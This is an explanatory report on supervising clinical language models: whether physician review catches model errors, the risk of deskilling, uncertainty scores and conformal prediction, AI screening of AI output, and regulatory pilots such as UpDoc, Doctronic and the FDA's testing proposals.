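If reviewers miss most errors and also reject some good advice, a hospital might get better results by using an accurate model without human review. Rattan (2025), in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, raises the possibility that as systems improve, clinicians who once corrected errors may start to introduce them. Rattan doesn't think this has happened yet and describes current systems as fragile.

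In August 2026, JAMA published a perspective essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay argues that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, having humans correct it is likely to make the results worse. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in this conclusion, since Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

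The conditions under which this would happen are easy to state. As before, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong. Here *c* is the share of all errors that the reviewer corrects, not only the dangerous ones, and *r* is the share of right outputs that end up wrong after review. The error rate after review is:

$$e_{\text{after}} = e(1-c) + (1-e)r$$

Clinician review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds. This requires *ec* > (1 − *e*)*r*, where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that clinicians correct, and *r* is the share of its right answers that they change to wrong ones. As the model improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers that clinicians could wrongly change.

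Chanda and colleagues' published counts make it possible to work out all three quantities.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| Model wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians caught 31 of the model's 92 errors (34%), almost the same rate as for the draft replies. Before they saw the model's answer, they had been right in 48 of those 92 cases, so the wrong advice left them with 17 fewer correct answers. They also finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the model was right, or about 10%. In this experiment the physicians did better with the model than without it, but their score of 82.6% was still below the 87.5% the model would have scored alone.

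The condition is harder to meet with a stronger model. GPT-5 answered about 93% of the larger set of questions correctly. If reviewers caught one-third of its errors, they would improve accuracy on average only if they wrongly changed fewer than 2.5% of its correct answers. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the limit would be about 0.3%.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The JAMA essay also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining people with AI improved results where the people had been better than the AI, but where the AI had been better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. In a 2025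 review of 52 clinical studies, teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

The argument holds up well for average accuracy on written diagnostic problems, but it is a much weaker case for removing clinicians from real care. A written case contains the facts needed to solve it, whereas a doctor on a ward may have learned something from examining the patient or speaking to her daughter that never reached the model. Average accuracy also counts a harmless mistake and a fatal one equally, so a reviewer who wrongly changes several minor answers but stops one deadly prescription may still be worth having. The essay's best example from real patients is a trial in which people with type 2 diabetes reached their optimal insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial shows what the AI could do on a narrow task,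 but it did not compare it with the same AI under a physician's review.

The argument also applies less to drafts than to diagnoses. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians failed to use 67 of the model's right answers, and in 61 of those cases the physician had started with a wrong answer and didn't switch to the model's. A physician reading a discharge summary usually hasn't committed to a different version, and probably seldom replaces a true sentence with a false one. For summaries and messages, *r* is therefore likely to be close to zero, though nobody seems to have measured it. The main drawbacks of review there are that it takes the clinician's time and that the signature gives the next reader false reassurance.

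### Loss of skill

Reviewers could also get worse at finding errors over time if the software does the work that once kept them in practice. Sánchez's review found only one study that measured this directly. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

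The researchers did not assign procedures at random, so different patients, a change in season or some other trend could explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to tell whether the fall lasts. It is unclear whether the endoscopists lost skill or looked less carefully once they had got used to the prompts. There is better evidence that such software helps while it is running. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

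The colonoscopy result applies only loosely to text. An endoscopist searches a moving image for a shape, and the software draws attention to it. A physician who writes a discharge summary has to read the notes, decide what matters and put it in order. If a model does this for years, physicians could plausibly become worse at choosing what to include, and therefore at noticing what a draft leaves out, but the colonoscopy study can't confirm this. Subramanian and Rosner raise the related question of whether clinicians will begin to imitate the tool's habits, including its errors.

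Relying on a model's draft can also leave a physician knowing less about the patient, and this doesn't take months of exposure. A physician has to go through the patient's notes to write a summary, but can sign a draft without doing so. In the anticoagulant case, the discharging physician was still able to write a good summary, but he lacked knowledge of this patient. He might have come across the missing instruction if he had needed to write the summary himself.

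Junior doctors may have more at stake than their seniors, because they can fail to acquire skills that their seniors already have. In Xu and colleagues' study, medical students deferred to AI more than experienced physicians did, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. Neither finding shows that learning with AI keeps people inexperienced, because both describe only how inexperienced people respond to AI now.

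Sánchez proposes testing whether regular audits of clinicians' unassisted work could serve as a safety measure. For example, a hospital could ask physicians to write a few discharge summaries without the model each year, then count the omissions. To detect a decline, it would need a comparable count from before it introduced the model. Hospitals that already rely on model-drafted summaries may no longer be able to collect one.

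## Ways to help reviewers find errors

In experiments, physicians caught only about one-third of a language model's errors. Hospitals can try to help them catch more by flagging the outputs most likely to be wrong, or by changing when physicians see the model's advice. Uncertainty scores help when a model's answers to the same question vary, but they miss errors that the model makes consistently. In the workflow with the most evidence from real clinics, the clinician works first and the model then checks the result. In Kenya, this workflow improved clinicians' recorded diagnoses and treatment plans, but a large trial did not find that it improved patients' health.

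### Reading the most uncertain outputs first

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain an error, and software scores each output for uncertainty. If the 200 most uncertain outputs contain 60% of the errors, a reviewer who reads only those 200 and finds every error in them will correct 30 errors and miss the other 20.

| What staff read | Share of the errors there that they find | Errors corrected | Errors left |
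|---|---|---|---|
| 200 outputs chosen at random | All | 10 | 40 |
| The 200 most uncertain outputs | All | 30 | 20 |
| The 200 most uncertain outputs | One-third | 10 | 40 |
| All 1,000 outputs | One-third | 17 | 33 |

The last two rows use the catch rate from the experiments. At that rate, ranking the outputs cuts the reading by four-fifths but leaves more errors uncaught than reading everything. Ranking is worthwhile only if reviewers use the time saved to check the flagged outputs properly. It may also help them stay alert, since 15% of the flagged outputs contain an error, compared with 5% overall.

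The other 800 outputs still contain 20 errors, or one in 40. Staff may assume that unflagged outputs are correct and miss these errors, much as the mammogram readers missed more cancers when the AI had marked nothing.

### Stated confidence

The simplest uncertainty score is the percentage a model gives when asked how confident it is in an answer. This score is reliable only if the model is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested this on 2,487 American exam questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was over 40 percentage points for Phi-3-Mini, a small model, and under 10 for GPT-4o. The probability a model assigned to its answer predicted whether the answer was right better than its stated confidence did, though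 only slightly better for GPT-4o.

Larger models are not always better calibrated. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of open models on questions about medical images and found that every model was overconfident, whatever its size. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (correlation at most 0.124), and the models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of their most serious errors. The share ranged from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. Those models are old, and newer ones may do better.

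A developer can correct overconfidence afterwards. *ConfTriage* (2026), a method for judging whether a lung nodule is malignant, uses a technique called Platt scaling. The developer collects cases with known answers and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, that convert the stated confidence *c* into a more realistic probability *p*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b$$

For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, a stated confidence of 95% becomes 81%. ConfTriage then passes cases below a threshold to a specialised deep-learning model. A hospital could pass them to a clinician instead.

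However, rescaling doesn't change the order of the cases as long as *a* is positive. If a model states 95% confidence for both right and wrong answers, both become 81%, and the reviewer still can't tell which to check. A model that is right 87% of the time and always states 87% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose what to review. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested only small models, but found that their stated confidence could not meaningfully separate right answers from wrong ones on questions that need several steps of clinical reasoning. Those are the questions on which a reviewer would most want help.

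### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Comparing the exact words would not work, because "restart after two days" and "resume 48 hours later" mean the same thing. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a solution by Farquhar and colleagues called semantic entropy. Software groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, and then measures how widely they are spread across the groups. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation, *p* for each group *k* is the share of answers in it, and the entropy is:

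$$S = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the woman in the anticoagulant case should restart her drug. Seven answers are "two days after the procedure", two are "after her follow-up X-ray", and one is "never". The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measured how well uncertainty scores identify wrong answers by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over several models, semantic entropy scored 0.760 on BioASQ and 0.702 on MedicalQA, two sets of biomedical questions. A measure based on the probability of the answer's wording scored 0.662 and 0.622.

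In the example of 1,000 outputs, a result of 0.702 would place about 22 of the 50 errors among the 200 most uncertain outputs, and 0.760 would place about 27 there. Reaching the 30 in the example would take about 0.80. These estimates assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as ready for use as a "safety gate", which is therefore too optimistic if staff don't read the outputs that pass it.

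The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works when the supplier keeps the model's internal probabilities secret. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* applies it to models that read scans for this reason. The disadvantages are that ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one, and a long summary has to be split into separate claims first.

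### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the reviewer a set of possible answers instead of a score. The hospital chooses how often the set must contain the right answer, say 90% of the time, and the method guarantees this on average.

The developer first runs the model on calibration cases with known answers. For each case, the software calculates a score, such as one minus the model's probability for the correct answer. With 99 cases, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new patient, the software keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, it keeps every answer with a probability of at least 15%. For a breathless patient, the model might give probabilities of 60% for a clot in the lung, 25% for pneumonia and 10% for heart failure, so the software would keep only the clot and pneumonia.

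The guarantee depends on the new case being exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means that it comes from the same source and could have appeared anywhere among them. The score of its correct answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* notes that this is the only assumption, so the guarantee holds even for a poor model. But a new hospital, a winter outbreak or an update to the model can break the assumption, and the developer then has to calibrate again.

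The method suits tasks with a fixed list of answers. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) uses it for multiple-choice medical questions. It sets aside 30% of the questions for calibration and treats a larger set of answers as a sign of uncertainty. *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* uses the method to give human coders a shortlist of cause-of-death codes. A discharge summary has no fixed list of answers, so the method doesn't directly apply.

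The guarantee also does not ensure that the set will be useful. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) predicted early births from the electrical activity of the womb, without a language model. Coverage was close to the 90% target, but 72.7% of the sets contained both possible outcomes and so gave the clinician no information. Those sets could not be wrong, so all the errors were in the 27.3% that contained a single outcome. If coverage was exactly 90%, these single-outcome sets were right only about 63% of the time.

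The method can also work badly for one group of patients even when average coverage is high. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* gave a GPT model the notes from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care and had it predict which patients would die. Coverage exceeded 90% overall but fell short for the patients who survived, because the model was overconfident in some of its wrong predictions. Calibrating separately for each outcome can reduce this problem, but it requires enough known cases of each.

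### Why confident errors escape

All three methods look for signs that the model is uncertain. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes one type of error that produces such signs, confabulation, in which a model that lacks the necessary knowledge gives arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next. Other errors are the same on every attempt. If a surgeon's note names the wrong kidney, a model that relies on the note will name the wrong kidney every time, and the entropy of its answers will be zero. The same can happen if the model learned an outdated dose.

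Omissions are particularly likely to go undetected. A model could summarise the woman's hospital stay ten times and leave out the anticoagulant every time. The question about restarting her drug would have exposed any doubt, but only if someone had thought to ask it. A hospital could use software to ask a fixed list of such questions about every record, such as whether anyone stopped a regular medicine and when it should restart, and compare the answers with the draft. This would catch only omissions that the questions cover.

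### Reminders and colour-coded warnings

Even a good uncertainty score helps only if clinicians act on it. *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, a randomised trial in Lahore, tests a way of presenting one. Physicians with at least ten hours of training in language models each review six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The design partly resembles the earlier Pakistani trial, in which trained physicians followed wrong advice, but adds a nudge for one group. The nudge combines a reminder of the model's typical accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

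The registration describes a planned study of about 50 physicians and reports no results, so it is not evidence that the nudge works. The design also tests the reminder and the colours together, so it can't show which of them causes any effect. The study's relevance to hospitals depends largely on how the colours are chosen. If they reliably turn red for planted errors, the study would show how physicians respond to accurate warnings. In practice, the colours would have to come from something like the scores above, and a high-confidence error would appear in green.

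### Who decides first

According to Columbia DBMI, physicians in Xu and colleagues' study of skin conditions deferred to advice they saw first, particularly when it included a language model's explanation. This suggests that it may help to ask clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the advice.

Whether the model or the clinician gave an opinion first made little difference to accuracy in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. They used a system that pointed out where their diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the model's. Clinicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when they did, compared with 75% with only conventional resources. The two findings are compatible, because deferring to a model helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. An average over all cases can't show which order protects better against a bad answer, so researchers would need to run a trial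 in which they plant errors and vary the order.

Deciding before seeing the model's output makes more sense for diagnoses and treatment plans than for documents, because a physician who writes a discharge summary before opening the model's draft saves no time.

### When the model takes the history and a physician reviews it

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system called guardrailed AMIE. One language-model agent interviews the patient by text. Another checks each message before it goes out and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or advice tailored to the patient. When the interview ends, the system drafts a message to the patient and a structured note with likely diagnoses and a plan. A physician reads these beside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a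 follow-up consultation. The physician can do this review at any time, but the patient receives no individual advice until it is finished.

The study used 60 scenarios played by actors. Early-career physicians and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews as AMIE, under the same restrictions. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done the interview. An automatic grader found the leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of AMIE's cases, 53.3% of the early-career physicians' and 63.3% of the other clinicians'. Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Both comparison groups were at a disadvantage because they had no training in interviewing by text or in withholding their advice.

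The review step was less successful than the interviews. The physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in only about 4 of AMIE's 60 cases and made them worse in 13. When early-career physicians did the interviews, the edits improved the diagnoses in 12 cases. This fits the condition in the previous section that review helps less, and can do harm, as the first draft gets better. Independent physicians also judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the AMIE cases.

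Vedadi and colleagues suggest that reviewers and raters may have disagreed about what a note is for, because the simulated cases had no real follow-up or billing. They also report that reviewers consistently corrected invented details. But the researchers planted no errors, so the study couldn't measure what share of errors reviewers catch. Reviewers found the work tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long, and some wanted to question the patient themselves.

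A later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested a different version of AMIE with real patients. AMIE interviewed 100 adults in Boston before their urgent-care appointments. This version did discuss possible diagnoses with patients, so a physician watched every conversation live. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they stepped in three times to add or correct something. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

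The patients then saw their own clinician, who had received the transcript and a summary. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), clinicians reported having had no chance to read either. This did little harm here because the clinician examined the patient anyway. In the guardrailed design, where the physician may never meet the patient, an unread transcript would remove the main safeguard. The Boston study had no control group. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger randomised study with the American healthcare provider Included Health.

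### When the model checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, a model checks the clinician's work rather than the other way round. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which used GPT-4o. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the model reviews it in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can overrule it.

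Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Clinicians ignored red alerts when there were too many, so Penda raised the threshold for some problems, such as gaps in the patient's history.

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Physicians who didn't know about the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. In the first month, before Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved, those with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been due to chance. After coaching, the share of their visits that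 ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts.

OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a model. Physicians who had examined the same patients then assessed both versions without knowing which was which.

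A larger trial of Penda's tool, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patients' health. It randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups of clinicians were spread very differently across clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

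Reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer credits the tool with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Rare benefits would be hard to detect in a trial of this size. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

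An expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered their response justified in only 284. With this design, clinicians failed to use good advice more often than they followed bad advice. Having already made a decision probably protects them from some of the model's errors, but it also makes them slower to correct their own. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, unlike Penda's earlier coaching, which may partly explain why so much good advice went unused.

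### A second model as a first screen

Hospitals can also have a second language model read every output and send only the suspicious ones to staff. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies of models that grade clinical text. In the 13 studies where it compares raw agreement, the models agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. They did best on narrow tasks with clear criteria, such as checking individual facts in an account of a hospital stay (89%), and worse on subjective ones, such as rating counselling (73%).

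Raw agreement is a poor measure when errors are rare. In the example of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, a screen that passed everything would agree with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time and find nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The useless screen has a kappa of 0, while perfect agreement gives 1. A screen that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound outputs is far more useful, because the 135 outputs it sends to staff contain 40 of the errors. Its raw agreement is 89.5%, lower than the useless screen's, but its kappa is higher, at about 0.39. Across ten studies in the review, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. A hospital most needs to know how many errors the screen misses, and neither raw agreement nor kappa measures that.

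Penda's data give some idea of these false negatives. When the model's final verdict on the treatment was green, physicians found a clinically meaningful treatment error in 33.6% of visits, compared with 68.1% when it was red. For diagnoses, the figures were 20.5% and 46.2%. The widths of the published confidence intervals imply that diagnoses received roughly four times as many green verdicts as red ones, so the green visits probably contained more diagnostic errors in total. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about the same whatever the colour. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the true rates are uncertain, but a green verdict was clearly not enough reason to skip review.

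Some errors are especially likely to pass an automated screen. Fox and colleagues' automated checker performed little better than chance at detecting missing facts. Li and colleagues warn that a model may overlook the same errors as the model it is checking, particularly if both come from the same family, and that it may reward fluent or confident writing. In one study they cite, a model's kappa for judging medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts, which is the kind of change a screen needs to detect.

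Shared weaknesses also limit what a hospital gains by combining methods. In the running example, the uncertainty score misses 20 of the 50 errors and the second model misses 10. If their misses were unrelated, both methods would miss only about 4 of the same errors. If the second model's misses were all confident errors, which the uncertainty score also misses, both would miss all 10, and adding the uncertainty score would catch nothing new. Using a second model from a different supplier may bring the number closer to 4, but a hospital can find out only by having people read some of the outputs that both methods passed.

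## Supervision when no clinician checks each output

Some products advise patients, or act for them, before any clinician has read the output. If a physician had to approve each message from an insulin app, the app would be of little use to a patient deciding on tonight's dose. Instead of case-by-case review, developers and regulators rely on preset limits, a narrow range of permitted tasks, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Two American products, UpDoc and Doctronic, are examples of this approach, though there is little public evidence yet about how their patients fare.

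### UpDoc and the insulin dose

UpDoc is a prescription app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the roles of a clinician, a conversational program and a dose calculator. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses by voice, by text or through a connected meter. The dose calculator, which is separate from the conversational program, then computes the dose from the clinician's settings. It is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

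Suppose a physician starts a patient on 10 units of insulin a day, sets a maximum of 30, and has the software add 2 units whenever the average of three morning readings is above 130. Because the software calculates the dose, a confused or insistent patient can't get the model to recommend 40 units, but the model can still pass on a wrong number. If the true readings are 115, 120 and 125, the average is 120 and the dose should stay the same. If the model records the 115 as 150, the average becomes about 132 and the software adds 2 units. The model could also omit the patient's remark about feeling shaky overnight, a possible sign of low blood glucose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies extracting the right facts from the conversation as the main remaining risk.

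The evidence in the FDA's summary mostly concerns other risks. UpDoc supplied usability studies with patients and clinicians, records of software testing, a risk analysis and cybersecurity documents. The summary's entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable". The FDA cleared the app on December 23, 2025 through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. UpDoc's app was compared with an insulin-dosing system called d-Nav. That comparison is reasonable for the dose calculator but provides little information about the conversation. The summary gives no figure for how often the app misrecorded what patients told it.

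Innolitics traces UpDoc to the Stanford trial of a voice-based insulin assistant discussed earlier. That trial ended in 2022, before the company described using GPT-4 and other language models.

It is unclear which version of the product the FDA reviewed. The summary does not mention language models. When UpDoc announced in June 2026 that its cleared product used them to talk to patients, Innolitics could not tell whether the company meant this clearance or a later one. In September, MedTech Dive reported that there was still no device on the market that used generative AI in a regulated way.

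The clearance also lets UpDoc make some future changes without a new submission. It may change the maximum dose that clinicians can set, redefine the symptoms that count as low blood glucose, and add languages or voice commands, provided all its tests pass and the dosing logic stays deterministic. Deterministic logic protects the dose calculation, but new voice commands could still introduce new speech-recognition errors in the readings.

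### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah waived some of its licensing rules for 12 months so that the company Doctronic could test a chatbot that decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions. According to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026), the chatbot asks about the patient's medication and history, checks a national pharmacy database, and either renews the prescription or refers the request to a physician.

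The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out the limits. Doctronic may renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must refer complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any time. Physicians' review then decreases in three phases:

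1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. A physician reviews each renewal soon after the chatbot has issued it.
3. Physicians review a random sample.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in a letter that it learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the state to suspend the pilot. The board has only an advisory role, and the state refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every decision. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene either.

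After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, though the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. The lack of incidents is weak evidence that the chatbot would be safe on its own, because a physician could still stop a bad renewal.

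News reports in July described the chatbot as renewing prescriptions without a doctor. That description would have been premature in April, when the pilot was still in its first phase. In October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described the reduction in oversight as a plan. It also reported early results, in which reviewing physicians agreed with the chatbot in 91% of cases, and in 97% after a second review. At launch, Doctronic had claimed a 99% match with physicians' treatment plans (Deseret News, 2026).

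If both percentages cover the same cases, the second review sided with the chatbot in about two-thirds of the disagreements. The published figures don't show how many of the remaining 3% were renewals that the chatbot should have refused. Those errors can keep a patient on a harmful drug, whereas a wrongly refused renewal sends the patient to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report agreement separately for approvals and denials, which would help to show how many renewals were wrongly granted.

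Agreement between the physician and the chatbot also can't reveal a problem that neither has the information to see. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but a pharmacist can. In May, the state's AI office examined in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider. If a reviewing physician sees only what the chatbot collected, both could approve a drug that a recent blood test would have ruled out.

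The programme is expanding. Yesil reports that two other companies, August AI and Nolla Health, are moving into refills for chronic diseases and first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal, because no clinician has decided that the drug suits the patient.

### Testing products somewhat as clinicians are tested

In the August 2026 discussion paper that set out the two-axis risk framework, the FDA also asks how to test products that can receive almost any question. Medical schools can't test students on every case they might meet, so they test a range of skills and then supervise the students' work with patients. The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI, with laboratory tests followed by what it calls clinical confirmation.

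Innolitics lists ten elements that the laboratory tests could cover. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, asking the right follow-up questions, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question. Refusing legitimate requests out of excessive caution would also count against a product. An agent would have to pause for human approval before doing anything irreversible. The developer would have to test the finished product, since its prompts, sources and safeguards can change how the underlying model performs.

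Clinical confirmation could take five forms. The developer could run the product on past patients' data, run it during live care with its output hidden from staff (which the FDA calls shadow deployment), test it with actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its answers in real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every product.

Whether a product passes could depend on what it is compared with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two of the FDA's options, a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds a third, the care a patient would probably get without the product, which might be none. In the study of specialist advice described earlier, even the worst system's advice was less likely to cause severe harm than doing nothing. That system would pass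 if compared with no care, but would probably fail if compared with a panel of specialists.

The comparison with medical training also has a weakness. An examiner can assume that a student who calculates a dose correctly will do so again when the question is reworded, but language models are less predictable, as the paraphrased questions in the Finnish study of patient records showed. The FDA's proposed tests include reworded questions for this reason, though no test can cover every conversation.

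### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the developer monitors the product closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance and would benefit from lighter requirements, supports the idea. It argues that a pre-sale study tests one version of a product on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything.

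There is also a good statistical argument for the trade. If a product seriously harms one user in 2,000, a study of 300 people has only about a one in seven chance of including at least one case. Monitoring tens of thousands of users could reveal the pattern. But those users would bear the risk meanwhile, and the developer would learn of the harm only if someone connected it to the product. The trade therefore makes more sense for reversible, quickly visible errors than for a missed cancer that might take a year to appear.

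The FDA is already trying something similar with a pilot called TEMPO, which MedTech Dive says lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. Comments on the discussion paper closed on October 19. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA's main guidance on AI devices came years after its 2019 discussion paper.

### Whether AI should hold a licence

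Some researchers would go further and license clinical AI. Innolitics reports that the FDA paper cites a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, published in JAMA in 2026. Emanuel also co-wrote the essay arguing that human correction may eventually make AI's results worse. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the paper notes that several studies favour approaches inspired by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. Physicians must pass exams and complete a period of supervised practice to get a licence.

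In some ways, licensing would suit a general system better than device law does. The FDA clears a device for a stated purpose, such as adjusting insulin, but a system acting as a general practitioner would meet problems that nobody had listed. A licence could cover a broader scope of practice, and a regulator could restrict or suspend it if results worsened. Utah's phases for Doctronic already resemble supervised practice, although the state has waived rules for the chatbot without licensing it.

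In November 2026 the American Medical Association announced a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, and its press release distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. The association represents physicians, whose work and income licensed AI could threaten, but there are also practical objections to licensing. Software, unlike a physician, has no career to lose, so any deterrent against dangerous practice has to fall on a company. A supplier can also replace a model overnight, so a licence would have to apply to a particular version. And a fault in a widely used model could affect millions of people, far more than the patients of one physician with the same bad habit.

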